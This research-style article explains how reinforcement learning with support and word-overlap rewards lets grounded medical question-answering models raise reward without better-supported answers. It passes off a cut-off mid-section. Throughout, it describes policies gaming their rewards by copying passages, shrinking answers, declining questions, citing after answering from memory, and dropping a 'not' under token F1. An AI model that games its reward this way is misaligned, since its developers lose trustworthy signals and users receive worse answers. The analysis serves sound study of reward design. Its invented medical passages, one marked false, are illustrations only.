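# Reward hacking in grounded question answering: how a model can earn more reward without better-supported answers

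## How a grounded answer is produced, checked and rewarded

Grounded question answering means answering a question from retrieved documents, so that a reader can check each claim against them. A language model on its own relies on what it learned in training, and it can write a fluent medical answer without supporting evidence. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step, in which software finds relevant passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers.

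*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models frequently give unsupported answers even when the relevant text is in the input. Some developers therefore train grounded systems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. This score, called the reward, is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A model can sometimes raise it without giving better-supported answers, which is roughly what researchers mean by reward hacking. How that happens depends on what the program measures at each step.

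### From question to answer

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a medical system of this kind with the question "Could eating psoriasis flakes cause prion disease?" Psoriasis is a disease that makes the skin shed scales. Prion diseases are rare, fatal brain diseases.

Ji and colleagues train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it chooses what to do next. At each turn, the policy writes a search query, a request to check a draft, or a final answer. A query goes to the retriever, a separate program that training doesn't change. The retriever turns the query into a list of 768 numbers, compares it with the stored lists for 26 million passages, and returns the five closest passages. The passages come from PubMed abstracts, medical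 textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia's medical pages. The software joins the five passages, cuts the result to 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds it to the policy's input. These passages are the evidence, and one complete attempt at the question, including its searches, is a rollout.

Suppose the retriever returns the two passages below and the policy writes the answer under them. All three texts were invented to show how the scoring works and are not a source of medical information.

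> Passage A (constructed): Psoriasis is a long-lasting skin disease. Skin cells build up too fast, die and come away as dry flakes. Touching the flakes does not spread the disease.
>
> Passage B (constructed): Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases, which destroy brain tissue. A small number of people caught one by eating beef from infected cattle.
>
> Answer (constructed): Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells. Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases. Eating psoriasis flakes has never given anyone a prion disease. Nobody catches a prion disease from food.

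### Claims and verdicts

The next program in the chain is the checker, a model or rule that judges whether the evidence supports what the answer asserts. It works on claims, which are single checkable statements taken from the answer. Ji and colleagues tried two ways of extracting them. The simpler method splits the text at full stops. The other takes more compute and has a second language model rewrite the answer as a list of single facts. The choice matters for longer sentences. If the policy had written "Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells, and nobody catches a prion disease from food", splitting at full stops would give one claim with a supported half and a contradicted half, and one verdict would have to cover both. In the constructed answer, each sentence is a single claim.

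Most checkers perform natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the first bears on the second. Here the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. There are three possible verdicts:

- entailed: if the evidence is true, the claim is true as well;
- contradicted: if the evidence is true, the claim is false;
- neutral: the evidence settles the matter neither way.

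The model usually gives a probability for each of the three, as in the checker that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, use to steer answers while a model is writing them, outside training. The largest probability fixes the verdict and can serve as the checker's confidence in it. With confidences chosen for easy arithmetic, the constructed answer might come out like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | Ground for the verdict |
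|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells. | entailed | 0.9 | Passage A |
| 2. Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases. | entailed | 0.9 | Passage B, in the same words |
| 3. Eating psoriasis flakes has never given anyone a prion disease. | neutral | 0.7 | neither passage covers it |
| 4. Nobody catches a prion disease from food. | contradicted | 0.8 | Passage B, on infected beef |

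Two claims of four have support, so the support rate (the share of claims that a named checker labels as entailed) is 50%.

Claim 3 is the only one that answers the patient's question, and it is the neutral one. It may well be true, but it is not supported, because "supported" means entailed by the evidence at hand. A supported claim can also be false, if the passage it follows from is wrong. In their survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish content that contradicts its source from content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. They note that much of the second kind is factual. In work on automatic summaries, more than half of the entities that models had added without support were correct.

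Checkers also make ordinary mistakes. One of the checkers Ji and colleagues built is a small biomedical model trained on 11,232 sentence pairs, each matching a line from a hospital discharge summary with a hypothesis written by a physician. Its accuracy on test pairs from the same collection was 84.1%, so about one verdict in six is wrong even before a policy is trained against it.

Checkers also differ in how they combine several passages. Ji and colleagues join the evidence into one premise for this checker. Xu and colleagues compare each sentence with each snippet separately and keep the best score. For example, Passage B contradicts claim 4, while Passage A is neutral toward it. If neutral scores higher than contradicted, this method keeps the neutral score and drops the contradiction. Tamo and colleagues keep the score with the largest absolute value, so the contradiction stays. Two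 checkers can therefore give the same answer and evidence different scores even when they agree on every pair of sentence and passage.

### Comparing the answer with a reference

Verdicts measure only support, so developers usually check whether an answer is right by using overlap metrics to compare it with an expert's reference answer. A constructed example of such a reference is "No. Psoriasis flakes are dead skin, and eating them does not cause prion disease."

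A program scores exact match as 1 if the answer and the reference are identical, ignoring case, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. The constructed answer scores 0.

Token F1 scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Excluding articles, the answer has 26 words and the reference has 14, and they have nine in common ("disease" and "diseases" count as different words). Precision is therefore 9/26, recall is 9/14 and F1 is 0.45.

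ROUGE is a family of scores made for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words they share. The constructed answer contains six of the reference's 13 word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) does not require two texts to use identical words. It uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages those similarities.

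Exact match and token F1 are standard scores for datasets such as *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), where every answer is a short span of a Wikipedia passage. They work badly in medicine, where a correct answer can be a synonym or paraphrase of the reference. *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) drops string matching for this reason and has a large language model compare each answer with the reference and give it 2, 1 or 0 points.

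A clinician could do this better, but not at this volume. Ji and colleagues train on 1,513 questions. With eight rollouts per question, a common number, one pass over the set yields 12,104 answers, which would take about 400 hours to read at an assumed two minutes each. Their small checker returns its verdicts on a typical rollout in under 50 milliseconds, and a whole training run takes about two hours. The policy also changes as it trains, so nobody can score its answers in advance.

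### Two reward formulas

A reward computed from a checker's verdicts is a support reward; many papers call it a faithfulness reward. The simplest one is just the support rate with sentences in place of claims. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, who work on general questions and not medical ones, write it as

R = (number of supported sentences) / (number of sentences)

where a sentence counts as supported if the checker's probability that the passages support it reaches a set threshold. The constructed answer earns 2/4 = 0.5. This reward needs no reference answer, which is a large part of its appeal. It also makes no difference between neutral and contradicted, so the false sentence about food costs exactly as much as the unverified one about flakes.

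Ji and colleagues use a richer formula:

R = r_base × (1 + α × φ) + P_fmt

The first term, r_base, represents correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a weighted sum of exact match (weight 0.583), token F1 (0.25) and a format score (0.167) that reaches its maximum once the answer is 80 characters long. The second, φ, is the average of the claims' scores. Each claim scores +1 if entailed, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, multiplied by the checker's confidence. Contradiction weighs more than entailment because the developers consider a medical claim that contradicts the evidence strictly worse than an unverified one. The constant α sets how strongly the checker influences the reward, and they keep it at 1. P_fmt is a penalty for bad format. It is −0.5 if the answer lacks its enclosing markers, −0.3 if the answer is shorter than 50 characters, and 0 otherwise.

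For the constructed answer the sum goes as follows.

- r_base = 0.583 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.167 × 1 = 0.279
- φ = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0 − 1.5 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.15
- P_fmt = 0, assuming that the markers are in place
- R = 0.279 × (1 + 0.15) + 0 = 0.32

If claim 4 were neutral instead of contradicted, φ would be 0.45 and R would be 0.40. The simpler reward would stay at 0.5.

Ji and colleagues chose a product over a sum so that verdicts count for little when r_base is close to zero. In a sum, a policy could make up for a wrong answer with well-supported but irrelevant claims. The protection is incomplete because r_base contains the format score. An 80-character answer that shares no word with the reference still has an r_base of 0.167, and a full set of confident entailments doubles it to 0.33, slightly more than the constructed answer gets. More than half of r_base also depends on an exact match, which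 an answer of several sentences will almost never achieve. Without one, r_base cannot go above 0.417. The paper also states that φ lies between −1 and +1, but the weights alone do not ensure this, since φ would be −1.5 for an answer whose every claim is contradicted with full confidence.

### EvidenceRL and VERITAS

Two published systems show how differently developers weigh support against correctness.

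EvidenceRL, a system by Tamo and colleagues, diagnoses heart patients in intensive care from their records, and a second version answers questions from the American bar examination. The medical version was trained on 3,700 cases. Its reward gives 1 point for valid format, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for grounding. To score grounding, an NLI model compares the policy's written reasoning with each section of the patient's record and each retrieved passage, and computes the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. The score with the largest absolute value is rescaled to between 0 and 1 and then doubled. Correctness is also scored automatically during training, and a proposed diagnosis counts as correct if its vector representation is close enough to that of a recorded diagnosis. Tamo and colleagues present training without human preference labels as one of their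 contributions.

Because the reward is a sum, well-supported reasoning can make up for a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis with perfectly entailed reasoning earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 points, the same as a right diagnosis whose reasoning is neutral to all the evidence (1 + 1 + 1). This doesn't necessarily cause harm in practice, since reasoning that sticks to the record probably leads to the right diagnosis more often, and Tamo and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and grounding. For the smallest Llama model they trained, the accuracy score on the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the grounding score from 47.6 to 78.2. The grounding gain is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain, because the grounding score is computed by the same formula as the grounding reward, while a separate language model judged accuracy.

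*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, which was built for general questions over Wikipedia and, by contrast, gives correctness far more weight than support. Exact match has a weight of 1.0. A reward for reasoning that draws properly on the passages just retrieved has a weight of 0.05, and a reward for including the final answer in the reasoning before it has a weight of 0.02. A wrong answer with flawless use of evidence therefore earns 0.07. Zhou and colleagues had a large commercial model label 27,000 examples of good and bad evidence use, then trained a smaller model to imitate those labels, because using the large one throughout training would have been too slow and expensive. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the small model agreed with the human 91% of the time. Training leaves out the two support rewards for the first pass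 over the data, then phases them in. When they were included from the start, support scores rose but accuracy was lower, which Zhou and colleagues call a form of reward hacking.

### How rewards change the policy

A reward is just a number, and a training algorithm has to turn it into a change in the policy. Ji, Tamo and Pham and their colleagues all use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (VERITAS uses an older relative, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect.) GRPO has the policy produce a group of rollouts for the same question, eight of them in the work of Pham and colleagues, and gives rollout i the advantage

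A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when its advantage is negative. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

Suppose the constructed answer, with a reward of 0.32, is in a group of four whose rewards are 0.32, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.12. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the constructed answer has an advantage of +1. If the two answers with rewards of 0.12 are replaced by two with rewards of 0.52, the mean rises to 0.42 and the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The constructed answer then has an advantage of −1, although its own reward hasn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to the other answers to the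 same prompt.

Under the formula, adding a constant to every reward in the group leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, whether the rollouts were all excellent or all terrible. This is a practical danger with checkers. One that Ji and colleagues tested labelled over 97% of claims neutral, which holds φ near zero in nearly every rollout, so the verdicts no longer affect how the rollouts compare.

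GRPO also removes the scale of reward differences. Rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as 0.32, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.12 do. Giving part of the reward a tiny weight therefore keeps its effect tiny only while other parts vary within the group, which developers may overlook. When every rollout gets a question wrong in the same way, the tiny part is the only remaining source of difference, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that difference up to full size.

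In the systems described here, every token that the policy wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains a variant called process supervision, which scores intermediate steps separately, so tokens at different steps can receive different values. In the first group of four above, the constructed answer had an advantage of +1. The update therefore makes "Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells" and "Nobody catches a prion disease from food" more probable with equal weight, even though the checker marked the second claim as contradicted and the reward was lower for it.

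Much of this averages out over thousands of questions. Contradicted claims lower an answer's reward, so they appear more often in rollouts with a negative advantage, and on balance training makes them less likely. But training reinforces whatever tends to occur in higher-scoring rollouts, whether or not it caused the higher scores. This could be a careful reading of Passage B, a certain length, or a habit of repeating the evidence word for word.

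## What counts as reward hacking when the reward measures support

### A strict definition and a weaker one

A support reward is a proxy, the usual name for a stand-in reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a proxy can mislead. Let J_proxy(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J_true(π) its average under the true reward, which scores exactly what the developers want. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

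J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy changes the policy from π to π′ and this change raises the proxy but lowers the intended quality.

Suppose the reward is the share of supported sentences, and a policy answers the psoriasis question with the first three sentences of the constructed answer. Two of the three are supported, so the reward is 0.67. After training, the policy writes only "Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases." The reward rises to 1, but the patient no longer gets an answer. If this happens across many questions, the system gets worse while its average reward rises.

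The definition compares averages over many attempts, so reward hacking is a change in a policy rather than a feature of one answer. The definition also describes only a possibility, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which training on hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

The definition misses some cases in grounded answering because it requires the true reward to fall. Suppose a policy that used to write the full constructed answer, two of whose four sentences are supported, now adds the three sentences of Passage A word for word. The reward rises from 2/4 (0.50) to 5/7 (0.71). The unverified sentence about flakes and the false one about food remain, and the policy's own sentences are exactly as reliable as before. Nothing has necessarily become worse, but a developer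 watching the reward would think that grounding had improved.

A second formal definition, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), has the same gap. It counts the policy that does best under the proxy as reward hacking if that policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, but it still requires the true reward to fall.

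In the weaker sense, which suits support rewards better, reward hacking means that the reward rises but support does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, defines it in roughly this way, as improving a measured objective through omissions or artifacts instead of a better outcome. "Support" has to mean more than the support rate here, since copying Passage A raised that too. Pham and colleagues check whether fewer of the sentences a policy writes itself are unsupported by the evidence. They also require that the policy not achieve this by copying more, writing less, refusing more often or writing emptier sentences.

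### Five properties of an answer

Whether support has improved is easy to confuse with whether the answer has improved in some other way. Five properties need separating:

- supported: the evidence entails every claim in the answer;
- true: the claims are correct, whatever the evidence says;
- complete: the answer leaves out nothing that the person asking needs, which studies usually judge against an expert's reference;
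- responsive: the answer addresses the question;
- derived: the policy actually used the evidence to produce the answer.

The psoriasis question can separate any two of them. One more passage is needed for this, and it is false as well as invented.

> Passage C (constructed and false): Psoriasis flakes contain prions. Eating the flakes causes prion disease.

Only the first answer below has Passage C in its evidence. The others have passages A and B.

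| Answer and where it came from | Supported | True | Complete | Responsive | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Psoriasis flakes contain prions." From Passage C | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases." From Passage B | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases." From memory | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "No. Psoriasis flakes are dead skin, and eating them does not cause prion disease." From memory | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

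Every two columns differ in at least one row, so no two are equivalent. A support reward measures only the first column. The last answer is the best for the patient, but it is the only one of the four that would lose reward for lack of support.

The second and third answers are the same text, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or may produce "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In "faithfulness reward", the word refers to support alone.

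### Supported but false

The best-known evidence that an answer can be supported without being true comes from GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was built to attach a verbatim quotation from a web page to each answer. A second model, trained on human ratings, supplies its reward. The raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose which of two answers they preferred.

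Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating popular falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though it is not true. Over the whole test they found 59.3% of answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The underlying model, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2% on truthful and informative answers. (These figures are for a version that wrote 16 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, without reinforcement learning.)

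Part of the problem is that a system can quote a denial only if somebody has published one. GopherCite gave a true, supported answer about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which published articles debunk. Menick and colleagues found it much harder to support a true answer when nobody has published a denial of the falsehood. For the psoriasis question, there may well be no medical page saying that eating the flakes is harmless, while one page with a scare story is enough to support the wrong answer.

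Whether the "wings" answer counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers want the reward to stand for. If they want only support, it isn't reward hacking, because the answer is supported. If they want truth, it is reward hacking when training makes such answers more common while the reward rises. GopherCite's raters had instructions to reject answers they knew to be false, so its reward was at least partly aimed at truth. TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, so the 22.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary medical questions.

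Menick and colleagues also describe supported answers that fail in other ways. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside and gave a supporting quotation, but this didn't answer the question. Menick and colleagues warn that a quotation can also be cherry-picked, for example from a study that later researchers failed to replicate. An answer based on that quotation is supported but badly incomplete.

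### Hard cases

A nurse who asks for the exact wording of a psoriasis guideline should get it word for word, but a patient who asks what the guideline means for her probably should not. Whether copying is appropriate in a single answer depends on what the user asked for. To judge a policy, one has to know whether copying also increased on questions that call for an explanation. The reward that Pham and colleagues propose gives no credit to any copied sentence, which suits explanations but means the right answer for the nurse would earn nothing.

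Declining to answer is reward hacking when a policy earns more reward by refusing questions it could have answered from the passages. "The passages do not say" is a good reply to the psoriasis question, because neither Passage A nor Passage B settles it. The same reply to "What causes prion diseases?" would be a failure, since Passage B contains the answer. Menick and colleagues show that selection alone can raise measured support. When GopherCite declined the 30% of short factual questions with the lowest predicted ratings, the share of supported and plausible answers rose from 80% to over 90%. The system declines openly, and they report how many questions it attempts, without which the improvement would look like better grounding.

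Ji and colleagues report that one of their trained policies answered the psoriasis question with "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim and labelled it entailed. Ji and colleagues count the reply as reward hacking, but the reply alone is weak evidence, since some patients would be happy with one line. A one-line answer that covers everything in the reference is not hacking, even if it earns full reward. However, the policy's average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters, and the reference answers in their test data run to more than 500, so the shorter answers probably left out things a patient needed.

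**A model can answer correctly from memory and then find a citation that fits.** A reader who follows the citation will find support for the answer. The question is whether different evidence would have changed the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this by replacing a value everywhere in the passages with a false one and asking the question again. In Passage B, for example, one could change "beef from infected cattle" to "milk from infected goats". If the policy still answers "beef", it answered from memory.

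On general questions over Wikipedia, Abbas and colleagues found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Ji and colleagues train, the rate was 8.2%, ranging from 4.6% to 16.3% depending on how far the false date was from the real one. An NLI checker was no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

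Other estimates differ widely. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, while *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026), which also swapped values in passages, found that only 1.5% of citations in 418 answers played no part in producing the answer. The opposite fault was more common in that study, where answers failed to cite 20.7% of the passages they depended on. The tests and models differ, so the numbers can't simply be averaged. None of these figures measures the effect of training on a support reward, and unfaithful citation clearly occurs without such training.

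A citation found after the policy has chosen its answer is therefore evidence of hacking only if such answers grow more common as the reward rises and the developers wanted the policy to use the evidence. Menick and colleagues did not require the policy to use it. They wanted answers that a reader could check, and they say that their method does not guarantee that a quotation is the reason for a claim. Developers of a medical system have good reason to require that the policy use the evidence, because a policy that ignores its passages will miss a change in a guideline.

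A citation that does not support its claim is easier to catch. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends the right heart drug but explains its choice by citing a 38% reduction in events, when the trial found 14%. A checker can detect the error in the explanation by comparing the claim with the cited trial.

### Two things that look like reward hacking

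A support rate can change while the policy stays the same, in which case the change is a measurement artefact. Ji and colleagues scored one set of answers with two checkers and got support rates of 0% and 80.1%. The checker that gave 0% gave 35.7% when they raised its evidence limit from 256 to 768 tokens. Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem when they at first replaced values in the text of the passages but not in the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory. To rule out an artefact, developers can rescore the starting model's answers with the same checker and settings used for the trained policy. If the starting model's support rate rises as much as the trained policy's, training did not cause the rise.

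An ordinary training failure is harder to separate from hacking. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example from a teaching program in which an agent learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. When Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs, even though walking to the goal was still worth 6.38 after discounting for delay, against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent kept falling into the nearby pit before it had learned what the goal was worth. With a pit reward of +20, the pit was the best choice, and the agent went there again. Jueng counts only the +20 case as reward hacking.

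Nobody can calculate the best possible policy for a language model, so this test cannot be applied directly. It is also stricter than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, who note that many accepted examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy. A more practical test is to track the reward during training. If a policy stops searching and its reward falls or stays flat, the problem is an ordinary training failure, such as a checker that gives no signal. If the reward rises and support does not, the policy is hacking by Skalse and colleagues' weaker definition, even if some other behaviour would earn more. Jueng's distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. More exploration may help if well-grounded answers would earn the most reward, but not if the shortcut would.

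### Whether "hacking" misplaces the blame

One objection to the term "reward hacking" is that the policy has done nothing wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often means optimizing an objective exactly as specified, and *Proof-of-Use* (2025) says that formal treatments trace it to a misspecified proxy. If a formula gives full reward for one safe sentence, the people who wrote it are responsible for the result, and "hacking" makes it sound as if the software had cheated them.

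The objection is right about responsibility, but the term applies whether or not anyone is to blame. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of two policies and two rewards, without requiring a policy to have intentions or knowledge. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Krakovna and colleagues define the related term "specification gaming" as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. That definition refers only to the designers' intentions. A training update that makes copied sentences more probable is enough to make the two rewards diverge.

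A support reward can be hackable even if its developers specified it carefully. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. To be unhackable, a useful support reward would therefore have to agree with the developers' intentions about every pair of policies, which no real checker will do. The proof covers simplified, finite environments. It shows that some change in policy would raise the reward while making the answers worse, but not that training will find that change. Still, it is a good reason to limit how far training optimizes a reward and to check the result by other means.

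Asking what was badly specified helps developers decide what to fix. *AI Finds A Way* separates flawed rewards from environments that allow too much. If the formula gives full reward for one safe sentence, the developers need to change the formula. If a bug copied the policy's own draft into the evidence, every claim would support itself, and they would need to fix the software instead. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy, and a checker that accepts a false claim could count as either a flawed reward or a flawed environment.

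## Exploiting answer format and word overlap

Neither token F1 nor a reward for following the required format depends on the evidence, so a policy can raise both without reading any passages.

### The price of a missing "not"

The formula for token F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (answer length + reference length)

Suppose the reference for the psoriasis question is "eating psoriasis flakes does not cause prion disease", which has eight words. Three constructed answers would score as follows.

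| Answer | Length | Shared words | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eating psoriasis flakes does cause prion disease" | 7 | 7 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| "could eating psoriasis flakes cause prion disease" | 7 | 6 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| "there is no known risk of prion illness from skin scales" | 11 | 1 | 2/19 = 0.11 |

The false answer scores 0.93, the answer that only repeats the question scores 0.80, and the correct paraphrase scores 0.11. If GRPO compared only the false answer and the correct paraphrase, the false answer would have an advantage of +1 and the paraphrase −1.

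A policy that writes the reference earns 1, so training won't necessarily end with the false answer. But most of this reward is for phrasing an answer as the expert did, since replacing the paraphrase with the reference's wording adds 0.89, while restoring "not" to the false answer adds only 0.07.

Short answers have a similar problem under BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores shared word sequences. *Med-U1* (2025), a paper on training models to answer medical questions, gives an example in which the reference sentence says that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The model answered "6:01" and got a BLEU score of 0.01. The developers switched to a mix of exact match and ROUGE-L.

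### What ROUGE, BERTScore and concept matching repair

ROUGE takes word order into account. "Prion disease does not cause eating psoriasis flakes" is nonsense, but it has the same eight words as the reference, so its token F1 is 1. Its ROUGE-L is only 0.38, because no more than three of the words appear in the reference's order. However, dropping "not" leaves the other seven words in order, so the false answer still scores 0.93. ROUGE-2 lowers the false answer's score to 0.77 but gives 0 to the correct paraphrase, which shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference.

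BERTScore helps with the paraphrase, since it can match "illness" with "disease" and "scales" with "flakes". It probably helps much less with negation, because the score is an average and seven of the reference's eight words also appear in the false answer. The missing "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, so the exact drop in score depends on the language model used to compute them.

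*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) compares medical concepts instead of words. Software links phrases in the answer and the reference to UMLS, a large catalogue that gives synonyms the same identifier, and computes F1 on the two sets of identifiers. This score has a weight of 0.3 in the reward, alongside 0.6 for a language model judge and 0.1 for a consistency term. The developers added the consistency term because the policy otherwise learned early in training to pad and repeat itself. They expect concept matching to be harder to game than a learned reward model, since an answer has to name the right concepts, but they leave an adversarial test to future work. Negation seems an obvious case to test. A false answer that negates the reference names the same concepts, so it would probably get the same concept score as the reference itself, and only the judge could tell the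 two apart.

One remedy is to compare the relations between entities as well as the entities themselves. Lu and colleagues use a language model to score the final answer, but they still use overlap to reward the reasoning before it. They extract entities and relations from the reasoning and compare both with reference reasoning. A claim that flakes cause prion disease and a claim that they do not cause it contain the same entities but different relations, so the scores can differ if the extraction preserves the negation. When Lu and colleagues removed this part of the reward, the average test score of their Qwen2.5-7B policy fell from 56.0 to 52.6. This is evidence that the overlap reward improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that the reward is hard to game.

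### Repeating the question five times

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found the same weakness as in the psoriasis example across a whole dataset, ELI5. It contains open questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why almost all boats are white. Each question has about 12 reference answers from forum users, and a system's score is its best ROUGE-L against any of them.

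Krishna and colleagues compared working systems with two baselines that don't attempt to answer. One repeats the question five times, and the other returns the answer to a random training question.

| Source of the answer | ROUGE-L on the validation questions |
|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| RAG (the 2020 system of that name) | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval system | 18.5 |
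| System built by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| Longest reference answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |

Repeating the question beat both earlier systems here. On the hidden test set it scored 16.9, above RAG's 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR's 17.4. The repetition works because longer outputs tend to score higher against paragraph-length references. Against the eight-word psoriasis reference, it would lower the score from 0.80 for one copy of the question to 0.28 for five.

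The new system's answers also scored higher than the human answers on ROUGE-L, but volunteers who compared the two directly preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time.

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and had their system answer again. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2. Human judges only slightly preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages, 40% to 33%, and called the rest ties. This is probably because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could answer without the passages. A developer who tracked only ROUGE-L would not have noticed that the quality of the answers barely depended on the retrieved passages.

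These experiments show that ROUGE-L is easy to exploit, but not that reinforcement learning would find the exploit, because none of them involved training a policy on the score. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that Krishna and colleagues examined only ROUGE among automatic metrics, but their results also include token F1 scores. These have a similar problem, since the random training answer scored 17.8 on the validation questions and RAG scored 17.2.

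### Overlap rewards during training

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several rewards for training a model to write chest X-ray reports. One of them, RadGraph-F1, measures how much the clinical findings and their relations overlap with those in a radiologist's report. Training on RadGraph-F1 improved only that metric and produced very short reports, which the paper describes as strong signs of reward hacking. Training on the general-purpose BERTScore improved every metric, including the clinical ones, although it also produced longer reports, which may explain part of the gain on a metric that favours length. So a reward built from medical concepts isn't necessarily safer than a general one. The model described images and retrieved no passages, so the result concerns overlap rewards and not grounding.

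Policies that search before answering have shown the opposite problem. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which works on general questions, reports that an exact-match reward led the policy to write excessively long answers because these were more likely to include the right one. A strict exact match would give such answers 0, so the check was presumably looser. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared a strict exact match with a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. Under the looser rule, the policy often wrote long responses with irrelevant material. The strict rule led to shorter responses and worse test results.

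Token F1 seems like a sensible compromise because surplus words lower precision and a nearly correct answer still earns some reward. *ZeroSearch* adopted it to stop long answers, and *R1-Searcher* found that it improved average performance by up to 52.6% over strict exact match. *SAAS* (2026) still uses it as the accuracy reward because it gives a smoother signal than a binary right-or-wrong score.

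### When the policy stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Self-Correcting RAG*, got a less favourable result with token F1 in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They rebuilt Search-R1, a method for teaching a model to search and then answer, and varied one part of the training at a time. To compare rewards, they used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. The questions came from two general datasets, and each search returned three Wikipedia passages. The scores below are averages over seven test sets.

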